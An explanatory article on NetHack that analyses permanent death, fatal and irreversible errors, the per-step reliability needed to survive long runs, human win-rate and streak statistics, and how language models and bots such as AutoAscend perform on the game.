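# Permanent death, irreversible errors and compounding failure in long roguelike games

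## How a NetHack run works and what permanent death changes

A roguelike is a role-playing computer game in which the player leads a single character through a dungeon that the program generates for each new game. The genre is named after *Rogue* (1980), a game drawn in letters and punctuation marks on a text terminal. Play is turn-based, and the monsters stand still until the player gives a command, so a cornered player can think for an hour before moving. Death is permanent, so when the character dies, the player starts again on the first level with a new character and a new dungeon.

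NetHack is one of the oldest and hardest roguelike games. Its developers released the first version in 1987 and version 5.0.0 in May 2026. The player picks a role (Valkyrie, wizard, tourist and so on) and a race, and sets out to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of a dungeon of about fifty main levels, with more levels in side branches. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), a post from the software-testing company Antithesis, describes the route. The character goes down to the lowest level, takes the Amulet from a hostile high priest and carries it back up to the top of the dungeon. The character then travels through the Elemental Planes to the Astral Plane and must find the high altar of the right god and offer the Amulet there. The god grants the character immortality, and players call this win an ascension. A run is one game, from the character's creation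 to its death, its ascension or an experimenter's cutoff.

Hit points measure how much more damage a character can take, and the character dies when they reach zero. Killing monsters earns experience points, and enough of these raise the character's experience level, which brings more hit points and better abilities. Deeper dungeon levels hold more dangerous monsters, so a player who descends faster than the character grows soon meets monsters that can kill in a few blows. Hunger limits how slowly the player can descend. The character has to eat and food is limited, so the player can't rest for thousands of turns after every fight or live off weak monsters near the entrance.

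Many deaths in NetHack have little to do with combat. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games, lists some of the other dangers in a short quiz on the rules. Rotten food can blind the character, cause hallucinations or kill outright. A character who eats too much can choke to death. Walking up the stairs from the first level ends the game immediately.

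Magic items are also dangerous because the player does not know at first what they do. The game describes a potion only as "pink" or a ring only as "silver", and it shuffles these descriptions for every new run, so a silver ring that lets one character float may make the next one starve faster. An item may also be cursed, which can prevent the character from taking it off.

### How long a winning game lasts

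According to NetHack Wiki's *Speed ascension* page, most first wins take between 50,000 and 100,000 turns. A careful player who has read the guides can win in under 50,000 with most roles, and wins in under 30,000 are not uncommon. On one large public server, 10% of the accounts with at least one win have won in under 24,450 turns, and 1% in under 10,450. These two figures use each account's fastest win, so they make the typical game look shorter than it is.

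In the older versions in which players set most of the speed records, a win takes at least 2,000 turns because the character needs that long to qualify for an obligatory quest. The best players have come within a couple of hundred turns of this minimum, but they accept risks that an ordinary player would refuse because in a speed run, as NetHack Wiki puts it, "delay is as bad as death". A player who simply wants to win typically needs some tens of thousands of turns.

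### Turns, actions and decisions

A turn is a unit of time inside the game. An action is one command sent to the game. A decision is one choice by the player or one call to the model, and it may cover many actions.

Suppose a character stands in an empty corridor, twelve squares west of a staircase. A language model answers "far east" and the character runs to the stairs. This takes one decision, one action and, at ordinary walking speed, twelve turns. A message then fills the top of the screen, and the game waits for the command "more". Sending it takes another decision and another action, but no game time. Some software lets the model give all three commands at once (run east, clear the message, go down the stairs), so that one decision covers three actions and thirteen turns.

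Any measure of reliability depends on the unit used. If a whole run consisted of such three-command scripts, and one script in a thousand ended in death, the hazard (the probability that the run ends in failure at the next step, given that it has lasted so far) would be 1 in 1,000 per decision. Averaged over smaller steps, the same danger would be about 1 in 3,000 per action and 1 in 13,000 per turn. Someone who mistook the per-turn rate for the per-decision rate would underestimate the risk of each decision by a factor of about thirteen.

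The same confusion can make published lengths look contradictory. Paglieri and colleagues write that a winning game can involve hundreds of thousands of steps, well above the usual turn counts of first wins. Both can be right if a step means a command. Menus, prompts and messages all take commands that use up no turns, and a character with magical speed can act more than once a turn. But a single command like "far east" can take several turns, so steps can't be converted to turns at a fixed rate.

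### What permanent death takes away

NetHack lets players save a game only so that they can stop and continue later. The program deletes the saved game when the player resumes it, so the player cannot reload it after dying. Players can get around this by copying the file beforehand and restoring the copy after a death. The community calls this save scumming and regards it as cheating.

Suppose a player has a nine in ten chance of winning a fight. In a game with reloading, a player who loses can load the last save and try again, having lost only a few minutes and perhaps with a better plan now that the monster's attacks are known. In NetHack, a player who loses the fight also loses the character and everything it has collected, which late in a run means tens of thousands of turns of work. The odds are the same in both games, but the NetHack player has to decide beforehand whether the fight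 is worth the risk.

Permanent death also makes it riskier to identify unknown items by trying them. A player who could reload a save could drink a pink potion, note its effect, and then reload to get the potion back. Under permanent death, drinking the potion uses it up, and the player has to live with its effects. Players therefore look for indirect evidence, such as a shopkeeper's asking price, which narrows down what an item can be before they use it.

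Ryan and colleagues give a rough picture of NetHack without permanent death. Their system explores many possible courses of a game from the same seed, the number the program uses to generate its random events, and looks for one that ends in victory. When the character dies on one course, the search continues on another. They report that the system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. Part of that speed comes from computing power and the strategies its makers built in, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of permanent death. It does suggest that most dungeons contain a way to win. A player with one life has to find a winning path on the first attempt, without seeing where the alternatives lead.

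The player's knowledge survives the character's death. Someone whose character choked on a meal now knows that overeating kills. NetHack players call such an ending "Yet Another Stupid Death" and treat it as part of learning the game. The program also helps a little by offering, after each death, to identify everything the character was carrying. But only general knowledge carries over. The map of the old dungeon is useless in the new one, and so is the discovery that pink potions heal. An odd exception is that the program sometimes keeps the level on which a character died and inserts it into a later game, where the next character can find the remains and the possessions, many of them now cursed.

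A language model starts its first run with a lot of knowledge from its training data, which includes much of what people have written about NetHack. Playing does not change the model, so unless the software around it keeps notes, it starts the next run with no more knowledge than it had before. Its prior knowledge also helps less than one would expect. When Paglieri and colleagues asked GPT-4o about rotten food, it correctly described the danger, but it often died from eating rotten food when it played the game.

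### Why designers keep the rule

Permanent death in roguelikes began as a response to players reloading saved games. *Rogue* at first had no way to save, so players had to finish in one sitting. When its developers added saving, players reloaded until they got the best result, so the developers made the game delete the save file on loading. Michael Toy, one of the developers, has explained that they wanted to give weight to each decision, not to make the game painful. Nearly all later roguelikes have kept permanent death.

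Defenders of permanent death argue that players who can undo any choice have little reason to think hard about it. Critics answer that the rule punishes players with hours of repetition and rewards dull play, such as repeatedly fighting weak monsters because it is safe. NetHack's hunger clock partly addresses the second complaint. Permanent death also helps measure skill, a use its inventors did not have in mind. A score from a game with free reloading reflects both skill and the number of retries, whereas a single NetHack run tests whether a player can avoid disaster the first time, in a dungeon nobody has seen before.

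### How a language model plays

Most research on the game uses the NetHack Learning Environment, a version of NetHack that another program can control. It accepts commands and returns the symbols on the map, the character's statistics, the inventory and the latest message. Another tool, the NetHack Language Wrapper, turns this data into English sentences about what lies around the character, and turns words such as "north" or "apply" into commands.

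The harness is the software around the model that shows it the game, keeps its notes and carries out its commands. Paglieri and colleagues' benchmark uses a deliberately simple one. The model first receives a list of commands with a few tips, then at every step the English description and a map in text characters. It can look back over 16 observations, but the older ones include only messages and descriptions, because the full statistics and inventory would make the text too long. The model then names one command, so each decision is one action. If the command does not exist, the harness reports the error and carries out a default action, such as waiting or moving one step north. That would be harmless in most games, but a character next to a dangerous monster can lose a turn this way.

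Other harnesses give the model much more help. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a log of its past play that it can search with programs. In the blog post *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) describes a harness that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra built for itself, with no code from Kenny. The harness shows the model a terminal screen with some added structure, lets it send commands in batches, uses helper programs for tedious chores and keeps the model's memory in files. The model could also consult reference material, including the game's source code. A result from such a set-up depends on both the model and the harness, so comparing it with a score from the plain benchmark is weak evidence of which model plays better.

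### What a BALROG score means

NetHack awards points of its own, for killing monsters, collecting gold and much else. Paglieri and colleagues rejected these points as a measure of progress, since winning games end with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million of them. They turned to a large set of recorded human games. For each dungeon level they computed the share of the games reaching that level that ended in ascension, and they did the same for each experience level. If *d* is the deepest dungeon level an agent reaches in a run and *x* its highest experience level, then

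progression = 100% × the larger of *P*(*d*) and *Q*(*x*),

where *P*(*d*) is the share of human games won after reaching dungeon level *d*, and *Q*(*x*) the share won after reaching experience level *x*. By convention level 1 counts as 0% on both scales and an ascension as 100%.

Suppose that 1,000 of the human games reached a certain dungeon level and that 200 of those ended in a win. Any agent that reaches this level scores at least 20%, even if it dies on the next turn. The 20% is the share of those human games that were won, not the fraction of the game the agent has played or its own chance of winning from there. The people who got that deep had usually spent thousands of turns building a character who could survive at that depth, while an agent may have run down every staircase it saw and arrived with a weak one. The agent's low experience level does not reduce its score, because the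 formula takes the larger of the values for dungeon level and experience level.

Another reason depth is a rough guide is that players do not progress through the dungeon in a straight line. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a paper on training language agents in NetHack, points out that they turn back, revisit levels and enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines.

The scale is also very uneven. Few human games end in a win, so the upper levels of the dungeon add almost nothing to the score, which rises steeply only further on. In the first tests, in 2024, the best model averaged about 1.6% over five runs, and the furthest any run got was dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

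Models have since come much further. Kenny reports that GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September 2026, on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server for 37,140 turns. He links to the server's record of the game and knows of no earlier win by a language model. Ryan and colleagues consider the wins by AI agents and hand-written bots to date narrow, because they relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles. One win in three attempts is also too little evidence to estimate how often the same model would win again.

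## Fatal errors, lasting losses and positions that can no longer be saved

A NetHack player can make hundreds of mistakes in one run and still win. Most are recoverable, meaning the player can later regain what they lost. Some cause an irreversible loss, which is permanent but leaves the run winnable. A fatal error is a choice that kills the character at once or makes death unavoidable.

Starting a fight that takes half the character's hit points is a recoverable error if the character can get away and rest. Walking down into a level that proves too dangerous is also recoverable, as long as the stairs back up are within reach.

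Losing a character's only scroll of teleportation to a fire trap is irreversible. So is using a scroll of genocide, which wipes out one kind of monster for the rest of the run, on a harmless kind. The dungeon may hold another copy of either scroll, but the character has to do without it until the player finds one.

In NetHack, picking up a dead cockatrice with bare hands is a fatal error. This monster's touch turns living things to stone, and its corpse keeps that power, according to NetHackWiki. A living cockatrice can also start a slower petrification, which leaves the character a few turns to find a cure, such as eating lizard meat. A player who has lizard meat but spends those turns fighting also makes a fatal error, even if the fight goes well.

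Let *W*(*s*) be the best chance of winning from position *s* under any strategy. A recoverable error lowers *W* until the player repairs the damage. An irreversible loss lowers *W* by an amount the player cannot simply win back, and a fatal error lowers it to zero. The point of no return is when *W* reaches zero, which may be many turns before the character dies. In a game with many dice rolls, *W* is seldom exactly zero, because a monster can always miss five times in a row. In practice, "can no longer avoid death" has to mean that *W* is below something like one in a hundred.

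### Cases on the border

In NetHack, a wish gives the character almost any item the player names, and a run offers few wishes. Wasting one is an irreversible loss that can decide the run much later. Some late monsters cast the touch of death, which kills a character even at full health unless the character has magic resistance, according to NetHackWiki's *Touch of death*. NetHack Scoreboard's *Death Reasons*, which counts deaths in the game logs of many public servers, lists 1,580 from this spell. Some of those players may have spent a wish on something other than magic resistance. That choice was not a fatal error when they made it, because they had thousands of turns left to find the protection elsewhere.

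Angering a god in NetHack can be fatal or recoverable. Prayer is the game's main emergency remedy. NetHackWiki's *Delayed instadeath* describes a group of conditions that kill after a delay regardless of hit points, and a safe prayer cures most of them. A player who prays again too soon can anger the god and lose this remedy. Sometimes the god kills the character (the counts include 2,203 deaths from the wrath of Anhur, one of the game's many gods). Otherwise the player can usually make peace by sacrificing monsters at an altar, so the error is recoverable if the character has an altar nearby and faces no emergency in the meantime. Prayer also fails in Gehennom, the underworld below the main dungeon, so a mistake that prayer would repair on an upper level may be fatal there.

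A starving character with no food can still survive. The player can pray, and a friendly god will fill the character's stomach. An edible monster may also come along. If the god is angry and nothing edible appears, the character dies, though neither the wasted prayer nor the lack of food would have been fatal alone. Whether an error is fatal therefore depends on what else the character has left, and a list of "fatal mistakes" would be misleading unless it included the positions in which players made them.

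### Sudden death and attrition

Some fatal errors kill a character who is in no visible trouble. According to NetHack Scoreboard, the player a19 won eleven games in a row between December 2006 and July 2007, each with a different role. The twelfth game, with a gnomish Ranger, ended on dungeon level 11 on 14 February 2008. The Ranger had all 65 of her hit points, and the logged cause of death was "petrified by a cockatrice corpse".

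The log does not show how she touched the corpse. NetHackWiki lists many ways, including picking it up without gloves, eating it, and kicking it without boots. A blind character who walks onto its square also touches it, unless she is levitating. Some players put on gloves and wield the corpse as a weapon, since it turns most monsters to stone, and then die when they fall into a pit and land on it. These are the rules of older versions, and details may differ in NetHack 5.0.0, which brought more than 3,100 fixes and changes (LWN, *NetHack 5.0.0 released*, 2026). A player with eleven wins almost certainly knew that the corpse was deadly, so a lapse of attention or an accident is a better guess than ignorance.

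In UnNetHack, a variant of NetHack, cockatrice meat or a cockatrice egg can instantly petrify a character at full health. The ascension.run record *ettin, chaotic male human Rogue*, from a public server, describes a character who died with 118 of 118 hit points after tasting cockatrice meat. *Muad, lawful male human Priest*, from the same server, records a priest who died from a cockatrice egg with 200 of 200 hit points, after 30,650 moves. Carrying a lizard corpse would not have saved either character, because lizard meat cures slow petrification but, as NetHackWiki notes, not the instant kind.

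In attrition, by contrast, the character loses hit points, food and useful items over many decisions, none of which looks decisive. In *DYWYPI?*, a comment on the release of NetHack 5.0.0, tux3 (2026) describes a character who bumped into two wood nymphs, monsters that steal things, and then went back to them. After a thousand turns of fruitless pursuit through the dark mines, the character had lost everything and was fainting from hunger, and the player turned to prayer.

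A player can see attrition coming by watching hit points and hunger status. Watching them doesn't help with a cockatrice corpse, because avoiding that death depends on knowing a rule and remembering it at the right moment. An agent could therefore be good at avoiding one of these kinds of death and poor at avoiding the other.

### Working back from the killing blow

The blog post *Analyzing NetHack data, part 1*, from Econometrics and Free Software, reprints the final log of a gnomish Ranger killed by an ape on dungeon level 6, at turn 7,398. She had a maximum of 54 hit points. In the surviving messages, the ape lands 17 blows and she hits it with seven arrows.

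The log does not record her hit points after each blow, but an ape's claw does 1 to 3 points of damage and its bite 1 to 6, so working backwards from zero gives the range they must have been in. The table shows this range for her last four actions, ignoring the point or so she may have healed naturally.

| Her action, latest first | The ape's reply | Her hit points before the action |
|---|---|---|
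| Writes "Elbereth" in the dust | Two claw hits, and she dies | 2 to 6 |
| Shoots one arrow, which hits | Two claw hits and two bites | 6 to 24 |
| Shoots two arrows, one of which hits | One claw hit and one bite | 8 to 33 |
| Shoots two arrows, both of which hit | One claw hit | 9 to 36 |

Writing "Elbereth" on the floor frightens most monsters away. It did not stop this ape, perhaps because she misspelled it, which can happen when writing in dust. Even so, prayer may have been a better choice. NetHack's gods heal a character who is close to death if the player has not prayed too recently, and she was listed in the log as "piously aligned". If prayer was available, the run could still be saved until her last decision, but if she had prayed a few hundred turns earlier, the point of no return probably came before that.

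Before that, she had between 6 and 24 hit points and chose to shoot again. The map shows a staircase four steps away, but the ape would have hit her on the way and could have followed her up. Her pack held a potion of sleeping that she could have thrown at the ape, but she may not have known what it was, since the game identified her possessions only after she died.

She was also carrying so much that it slowed her down, which gave the ape extra attacks. Her cursed iron shoes, with a −4 penalty, protected her less than bare feet would have. Overfilling her pack and putting on those shoes were survivable errors, perhaps made thousands of turns earlier.

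No single error deserves all the blame for her death, since she might have lived with a lighter pack, better luck with the arrows, an earlier retreat or a prayer. Shooting may also have been the right choice, because seven arrows had already hit the ape and the next one might well have killed it. A player can die after a sound decision or survive a reckless one, so the outcome of one run is weak evidence about the quality of any decision in it. Wikihack's *Things To Do If You're Going to Die Next Turn* advises players to look for the strategic reasons for their trouble, not the tactical ones. In this case, that points to the pack and the shoes more than to the last arrow.

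A researcher who can copy the game could find the point of no return by experiment. *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a paper on robots that learn without a human resetting them, uses binary search for a similar purpose. It assumes that every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, so a researcher can test the middle of the recording, discard one half, and repeat. A run of 7,398 turns takes about 13 tests. In NetHack, each test would require a very strong player to play from the same position many times because of the game's randomness. If the player failed, the researcher still could not be sure whether the position was hopeless or the player was not good enough.

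### What the logs record

NetHack writes a short cause of death into its log at the end of each game. These are some of the all-time counts that NetHack Scoreboard gives for the standard game:

| Recorded cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Jackal | 67,063 |
| Dwarf | 65,532 |
| Soldier ant | 57,913 |
| Gnome lord | 53,645 |
| Small mimic | 52,825 |
| Starvation | 11,813 |
| Living cockatrice | 5,853 |
| Cockatrice corpse | 3,576 |
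| Choking on a food ration | 2,506 |

For comparison, the same list has 39,843 ascensions. Most of the top killers live near the start of the dungeon, so the counts mainly reflect how inexperienced players die. Econometrics and Free Software finds the same pattern in 322,485 games from 2001 to 2018. Soldier ants killed the most characters, ahead of jackals and dwarves. Dungeon level 7 was the most dangerous. Of the characters who died there or deeper, or who won, more than 35% died on that level. Half of all the games were over by turn 1,818, so these figures are of little use for explaining what ends a run at turn 30,000.

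Log entries often include a few words about the character's condition, which show that the recorded killer can have little to do with the mistake that decided the game. A newt is one of the weakest monsters in the game, yet 647 characters died to a newt "while frozen by a monster's gaze". That usually means the player had hit a floating eye, a harmless-looking monster that paralyses anyone who strikes it. The floating eye never attacks, so the log records whichever monster killed the helpless character. The most common entries of this kind account for more than 15,000 deaths.

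Hunger is another example. The log has 11,813 deaths from starvation, but it has separate entries for characters killed by a jackal, gnome or other monster "while fainted from lack of food". The most common of these entries add up to more than 12,000 deaths, so counting only "starvation" would miss over half of the deaths in which hunger was decisive.

Many recorded deaths were also not failures in the ordinary sense. The list has 48,370 characters who "slipped while mounting a saddled pony", and this was the most common death in NetHack Scoreboard's 2023 figures, with 9,157 cases compared with 4,141 deaths to dwarves. NetHackWiki's *Notable players* at least partly explains the number. A player called pots164 tries to die this way on the first turn whenever possible, because the message is funny. Anyone studying why serious runs fail has to remove such games first, and then read the final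 turns of the rest.

### Irreversibility in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using rewards. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, gave a formal definition of irreversibility for such agents. The degree of reversibility of an action *a* in a state *s* is

φ(*s*, *a*) = the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to *s* at some later step after taking *a* in *s*.

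A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An action is reversible if φ = 1 and irreversible if φ = 0. In a game with dice, φ may lie between 0 and 1. A second version, φ_K, counts only returns within *K* steps.

Whether an action is irreversible is a different question from whether the run is still winnable. Eating a food ration is irreversible but usually harmless, while a doomed character may still be able to make reversible moves, such as stepping left and right. Taken literally, the definition also makes every NetHack action that uses a turn irreversible, because the turn counter never goes back. Applying it usefully requires deciding which parts of the state matter, such as the character's position, health and possessions.

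Computing φ exactly is usually too hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate it from the order in which things happen. A character can visit a corridor and a room in either order, but a full potion always comes before the empty bottle. They take pairs of observations from recorded play, shuffle each pair, and train a neural network to predict which observation came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change was probably irreversible.

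They also prove that, for a fixed policy, the true probability of returning to the original state is at most twice φ̄, the average probability that the original state comes after the new one, given that both occur in the same recording. An estimate of 0.05 for φ̄ therefore means that the agent returns at most 10% of the time.

This measure reflects what the agent does, not what it could do, so stairs would look irreversible if the agent never went back up them. If a policy gives every action at least probability ρ, and some sequence can undo a given action within *K* steps, the guarantee for that action is only φ̄ ≥ ρ^*K*/2. In one position from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, undoing a single push takes at least 17 moves. With ρ = 0.1, the bound is then 5 in 10^18, which is far too small to be useful in practice.

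Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate in two ways. Reversibility-Aware Exploration subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent does something hard to undo. Reversibility-Aware Control filters out such actions and makes the agent choose again. With the penalty, an agent learned to solve every level in a set of 1,000 from Sokoban, a game in which one bad push can make a level unsolvable. With the filter, even an agent that chose its moves at random could balance a pole on a cart almost indefinitely in a test capped at 50,000 steps, while a standard learning agent reached at most 1,152. In another test, the filter kept an agent from trampling any grass while it learned to reach a goal, but slowed its learning.

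None of these tests used a roguelike, where the method would have several problems. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises its fixed time window, which misses long routes back to an earlier state, and its use of a single threshold for all situations. In NetHack, the network might also learn that gaining experience is irreversible, since low experience levels nearly always come before high ones. The filter would also forbid much of the game, because a character has to use up food, scrolls and potions to survive.

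### When an irreversible choice is right

Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that irreversibility can also be good, since an irreversible action such as killing a dangerous monster can permanently remove a risk. Their penalty method allows for this, because the agent can still take an irreversible action if the reward is large enough.

Players face the same trade-off when they drink an unidentified potion in an emergency. Suppose a character with no known means of escape has a 20% chance of surviving if she keeps fighting, and drinking an unknown potion raises this to 35% because it may be a healing potion. She should drink it, even though she cannot get it back and will probably die anyway. If she saved it, she would be unlikely to live long enough to use it. At full health, drinking it could be a mistake, because she can wait and the potion might be more useful later.

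## How reliable each step must be

A single fatal error is enough to end a run, whichever step it comes at. The chance of surviving a run is therefore the chance of surviving the first step, times the chance of surviving the second, and so on to the last. Suppose every step carries the same hazard *h*. The per-step reliability is then 1 − *h*, and the chance *S* of surviving *N* steps is

*S* = (1 − *h*)^*N*.

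If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the character, the character survives 100 steps about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 runs.

To find out how much hazard a player can afford, take logarithms of both sides, which gives ln *S* = *N* ln(1 − *h*). When *h* is small, ln(1 − *h*) is almost exactly −*h*, so

*h* ≈ −ln(*S*)/*N*.

The value of −ln(*S*) is 0.693 for a 50% chance of survival and 0.105 for a 90% chance. Dividing these by the length of the run gives the highest hazard that still meets the target:

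| Steps in the run | Hazard for 50% survival | Hazard for 90% survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,440 | 1 in 9,490 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 14,400 | 1 in 94,900 |
| 40,000 | 1 in 57,700 | 1 in 380,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 144,000 | 1 in 949,000 |

A careful NetHack player can win in under 50,000 turns with most roles, so 40,000 turns is a reasonable length to assume. To have a 50% chance of surviving that long, a player can average at most about 17 deaths per million turns. For a 90% chance, the limit is about 2.6 per million.

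The same formula shows how better play raises the chance of winning. Halving the hazard turns the chance of survival into its square root, so a player who wins 1% of runs would win 10% after one halving, 32% after two and 56% after three. Cutting the hazard by only about a third, from one death per 8,700 turns to one per 13,400, is enough to go from 1% to 5%. Progress is much slower near the top, where a player who wins 90% of runs has to cut the hazard by a factor of ten to win 99%.

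These figures equate surviving 40,000 turns with winning, and they count deaths from bad luck together with deaths from mistakes. They also assume every turn is equally dangerous, which is not true of any real dungeon.

### Changing the unit

Most turns in NetHack carry almost no risk, because the character is walking down an empty corridor or resting behind a closed door. Suppose that a run of 40,000 turns contains only 2,000 decisions at which a mistake could kill the character. To have a 50% chance of surviving the run, a player can make a fatal error in about one in 2,900 of these decisions, and for a 90% chance, one in 19,000. The 50% requirement is equivalent to one death in 57,700 turns, a rate twenty times lower because it also counts the safe turns.

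A claim that an agent is "99.99% reliable", meaning that it fails once in 10,000 steps, is meaningless unless "step" is defined. If the steps are dangerous decisions and a run has 2,000 of them, the agent survives 82% of its runs. If they are turns and a run has 40,000, it survives 1.8%. If they are actions and a run has 100,000, it survives about one run in 22,000.

An agent can also improve its reliability per action without playing better. Checking the inventory takes an action but no game time, so an agent that did this before every move would double its number of actions and halve its hazard per action. The number of decisions depends on the harness. In the one that *PRO-LONG* describes, the model can queue several commands, and the software interrupts the queue and prompts the model again when the character takes damage, a new monster appears or the dungeon level changes. Changing those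 rules would change the number of decisions in a run, and therefore the hazard per decision, even if the character took the same path through the dungeon.

### Why the human win rate says little about skill

By April 2025, NetHack Scoreboard had recorded 9,154,365 games of standard NetHack on public servers and in tournaments, of which 40,941, or a little under 0.45%, were wins. At that win rate, the formula gives one death per 7,400 turns, but this is not a good estimate of a typical player's hazard.

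One reason is that many of these games were never serious attempts. Some players create a character and quit at once if they don't like its starting equipment, which the community calls start scumming. NetHackWiki's *Start scumming* puts the share of such games on the server nethack.alt.org at about 34%, and more than half of them are Wizards, whose starting spells and magic items vary a lot. The figure is rough because the server counts every game in which the player quits or leaves the dungeon with fewer than 1,000 points. This misses players who let an unwanted character die and includes people who picked the wrong role by accident.

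Most of the games in the total come from that server, according to the NetHack Scoreboard's list of sources. If 34% of all games were start scums, excluding them would raise the win rate from 0.45% to about 0.68%.

The effect can be much larger for individual players. NetHack Scoreboard lists 214 wins in 931 games for the player DoktorL, plus 3,882 "scum" games. The site divides the wins by all 4,813 games, which gives a win rate of 4.4%. Without the scum games, the rate is 23%. Another account has 44 wins in 6,133 games, plus 4,551 scum games, and its win rate rises from 0.4% to 0.7% when the scum games are excluded.

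Even 23% is a poor guide to how well DoktorL can play. DoktorL's win rate is lowest with the Valkyrie, one of the easier roles, at 14 wins in 240 games, compared with 16 in 31 for the Caveman. Many of the Valkyrie games were probably quick restarts or attempts at something other than an ordinary win. DoktorL also won 17 games in a row in November 2023. A player with a constant 23% chance of winning each game would have about a one in a hundred million chance of such a streak anywhere in 931 games.

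The pooled rate also mixes very different players. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) collected 1.5 million games by 48,454 people on nethack.alt.org, with a median length of 3,766 turns. If every game had the same constant chance of ending on each turn, that median would imply that only 0.06% of games reach turn 40,000, far below the share that players actually win. Many short-lived beginners and a few very strong players would produce such a gap.

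Dividing deaths by turns played gives a more useful estimate for a single player. In their 15 most recent games on the scoreboard, up to May 2026, DoktorL won eight and died in seven, over a total of 332,277 turns. That is 2.1 deaths per 100,000 turns, close to the rate needed to win half of all 40,000-turn runs. DoktorL's eight wins took about 31,000 turns on average. For runs of that length, the formula predicts a win rate of 52%, compared with DoktorL's actual rate of 53%.

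Such close agreement is partly luck, because with only seven deaths the true hazard could easily be half or double the estimate. Four of the seven characters also died before turn 2,000, one of them on turn 8, while one of the other three died at turn 34,980 after getting the Amulet.

### What the longest winning streak shows

A winning streak avoids most of the trouble with restarts because a player can't discard a bad start and still claim the streak, at least on the same account. *Rules and scoring* for Junethack, a tournament for NetHack and its variants, defines a streak as consecutive games on one account.

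In August 2026, NetHackWiki listed the longest known streak as 61 wins in a row, by Tariru in version 3.6.0. The previous record was 29, by Adeon in version 3.4.3. The second-longest streak in version 3.6.0 was 19, by Grasshopper.

A streak with no losses limits how high the player's hazard can plausibly be, though it doesn't show that the hazard is zero. If Tariru had a probability *q* of losing each run, the chance of 61 straight wins would be (1 − *q*)^61, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/61, or 4.9%. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. The 3 approximates −ln(0.05), which is 2.996.

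At an assumed 40,000 turns per win, the streak covers 2.44 million turns, so the upper bound is 3 divided by 2.44 million, or about 1.2 deaths per million turns. This bound depends on the assumed game length. DoktorL's wins mostly took 25,000 to 40,000 turns, while the last five wins of another player's seven-game streak took 42,000 to 55,000. If Tariru needed only 30,000 turns per win, the bound would rise to 1.6 deaths per million turns, but the bound on losses per run would still be 4.9%.

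This calculation is too favourable to Tariru, because it treats the 61 games as if they had been chosen in advance, when they are known only because they were all wins. A person who tosses a coin for years and reports only the longest run of heads will seem to have an unusual coin. A fair estimate has to account for all the other places where a record streak could have started.

For a player who wins each game with probability *p*, the expected number of streaks of at least 61 wins in *n* games is

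*p*^61 × [1 + (*n* − 61)(1 − *p*)],

since such a streak can start with the first game or after any loss. Suppose Tariru played 300 serious games, a plausible number for someone with more than 200 wins in a single year. The expected number of such streaks falls to 0.05 when *p* is about 90%. The corrected upper bound on the hazard is then about 2.5 deaths per million turns, twice the simple figure.

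A harsher correction allows for other players who might have set the record. With twenty equally strong players, each playing 300 games, the same method gives a win rate of about 85% and a bound of about 4 deaths per million turns. There were probably fewer than twenty players as strong as Tariru, since his record is so far above the previous one. In the 2018 Junethack tournament, he also won all 13 variants without a loss, including some that were new to him. Those wins were not part of the 61-game streak, so they are separate evidence of skill, although they too are on record because they were exceptional.

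Even after correction, the best human play meets or nearly meets the requirement for 90% survival over 40,000 turns. If a run contains 2,000 dangerous decisions, a bound of 2.5 deaths per million turns means at most one fatal error in about 20,000 such decisions. A win rate near 90% is therefore possible despite NetHack's randomness, and most of the deaths of weaker players must have been avoidable at some point in the run.

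### Estimating an agent's hazard

The same method works for an AI agent, provided that the calculation handles cutoffs properly. If *D* is the number of deaths and *T* the total number of steps in all runs, the estimate is

*h* ≈ *D*/*T*.

A run that the experimenter stops early adds its steps to *T* but nothing to *D*. Suppose an experimenter stops any run that reaches 5,000 turns. Six of ten runs end in death after an average of 2,000 turns, and four reach the limit. The result is six deaths in 32,000 turns, or about one per 5,300. Leaving out the four unfinished runs would give one death per 2,000 turns, more than double the estimated death rate. Counting the cutoffs as deaths would give one per 3,200.

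The largest published set of agent games comes from AutoAscend, a hand-written bot that won a 2021 NetHack competition for AI programs. Hambro and colleagues recorded 109,545 of its games, totaling about 3.48 billion actions. If every game ended in death, AutoAscend died 3.1 times per 100,000 actions. If some games were cut off before death, the rate was lower. The median game lasted 20,414 turns, so if the risk of death were the same on every turn, it would be ln(2)/20,414, or about 3.4 deaths per 100,000 turns.

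By this measure the bot is within a factor of two of the 50% requirement. The formula predicts that 26% of its games would last 40,000 turns, but it wins far fewer than that. Hambro and colleagues found that its typical scores were orders of magnitude below those of winning games.

The bot lasts so long because it spends most of its time where the game is easiest. *Katakomba* (2023), a set of tools for training agents on recorded NetHack play, breaks its games down by role:

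| Role (all human) | Median length in turns | Median dungeon level at death |
|---|---|---|
| Monk | 42,400 | 4 |
| Valkyrie | 35,250 | 4 |
| Archeologist | 32,858 | 2 |
| Wizard | 19,809 | 1 |
| Healer | 18,051 | 1 |

The Monks have a median life of more than 40,000 turns, so they meet the requirement for 50% survival in the first table. But at least half of them died on dungeon level 4 or shallower, in a dungeon with about fifty main levels. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) helps explain why. In many games AutoAscend stays on the first level for a very long time and never goes much deeper before the game ends. In others it descends quickly, but the deepest level it reached in the games examined in the paper was 11.

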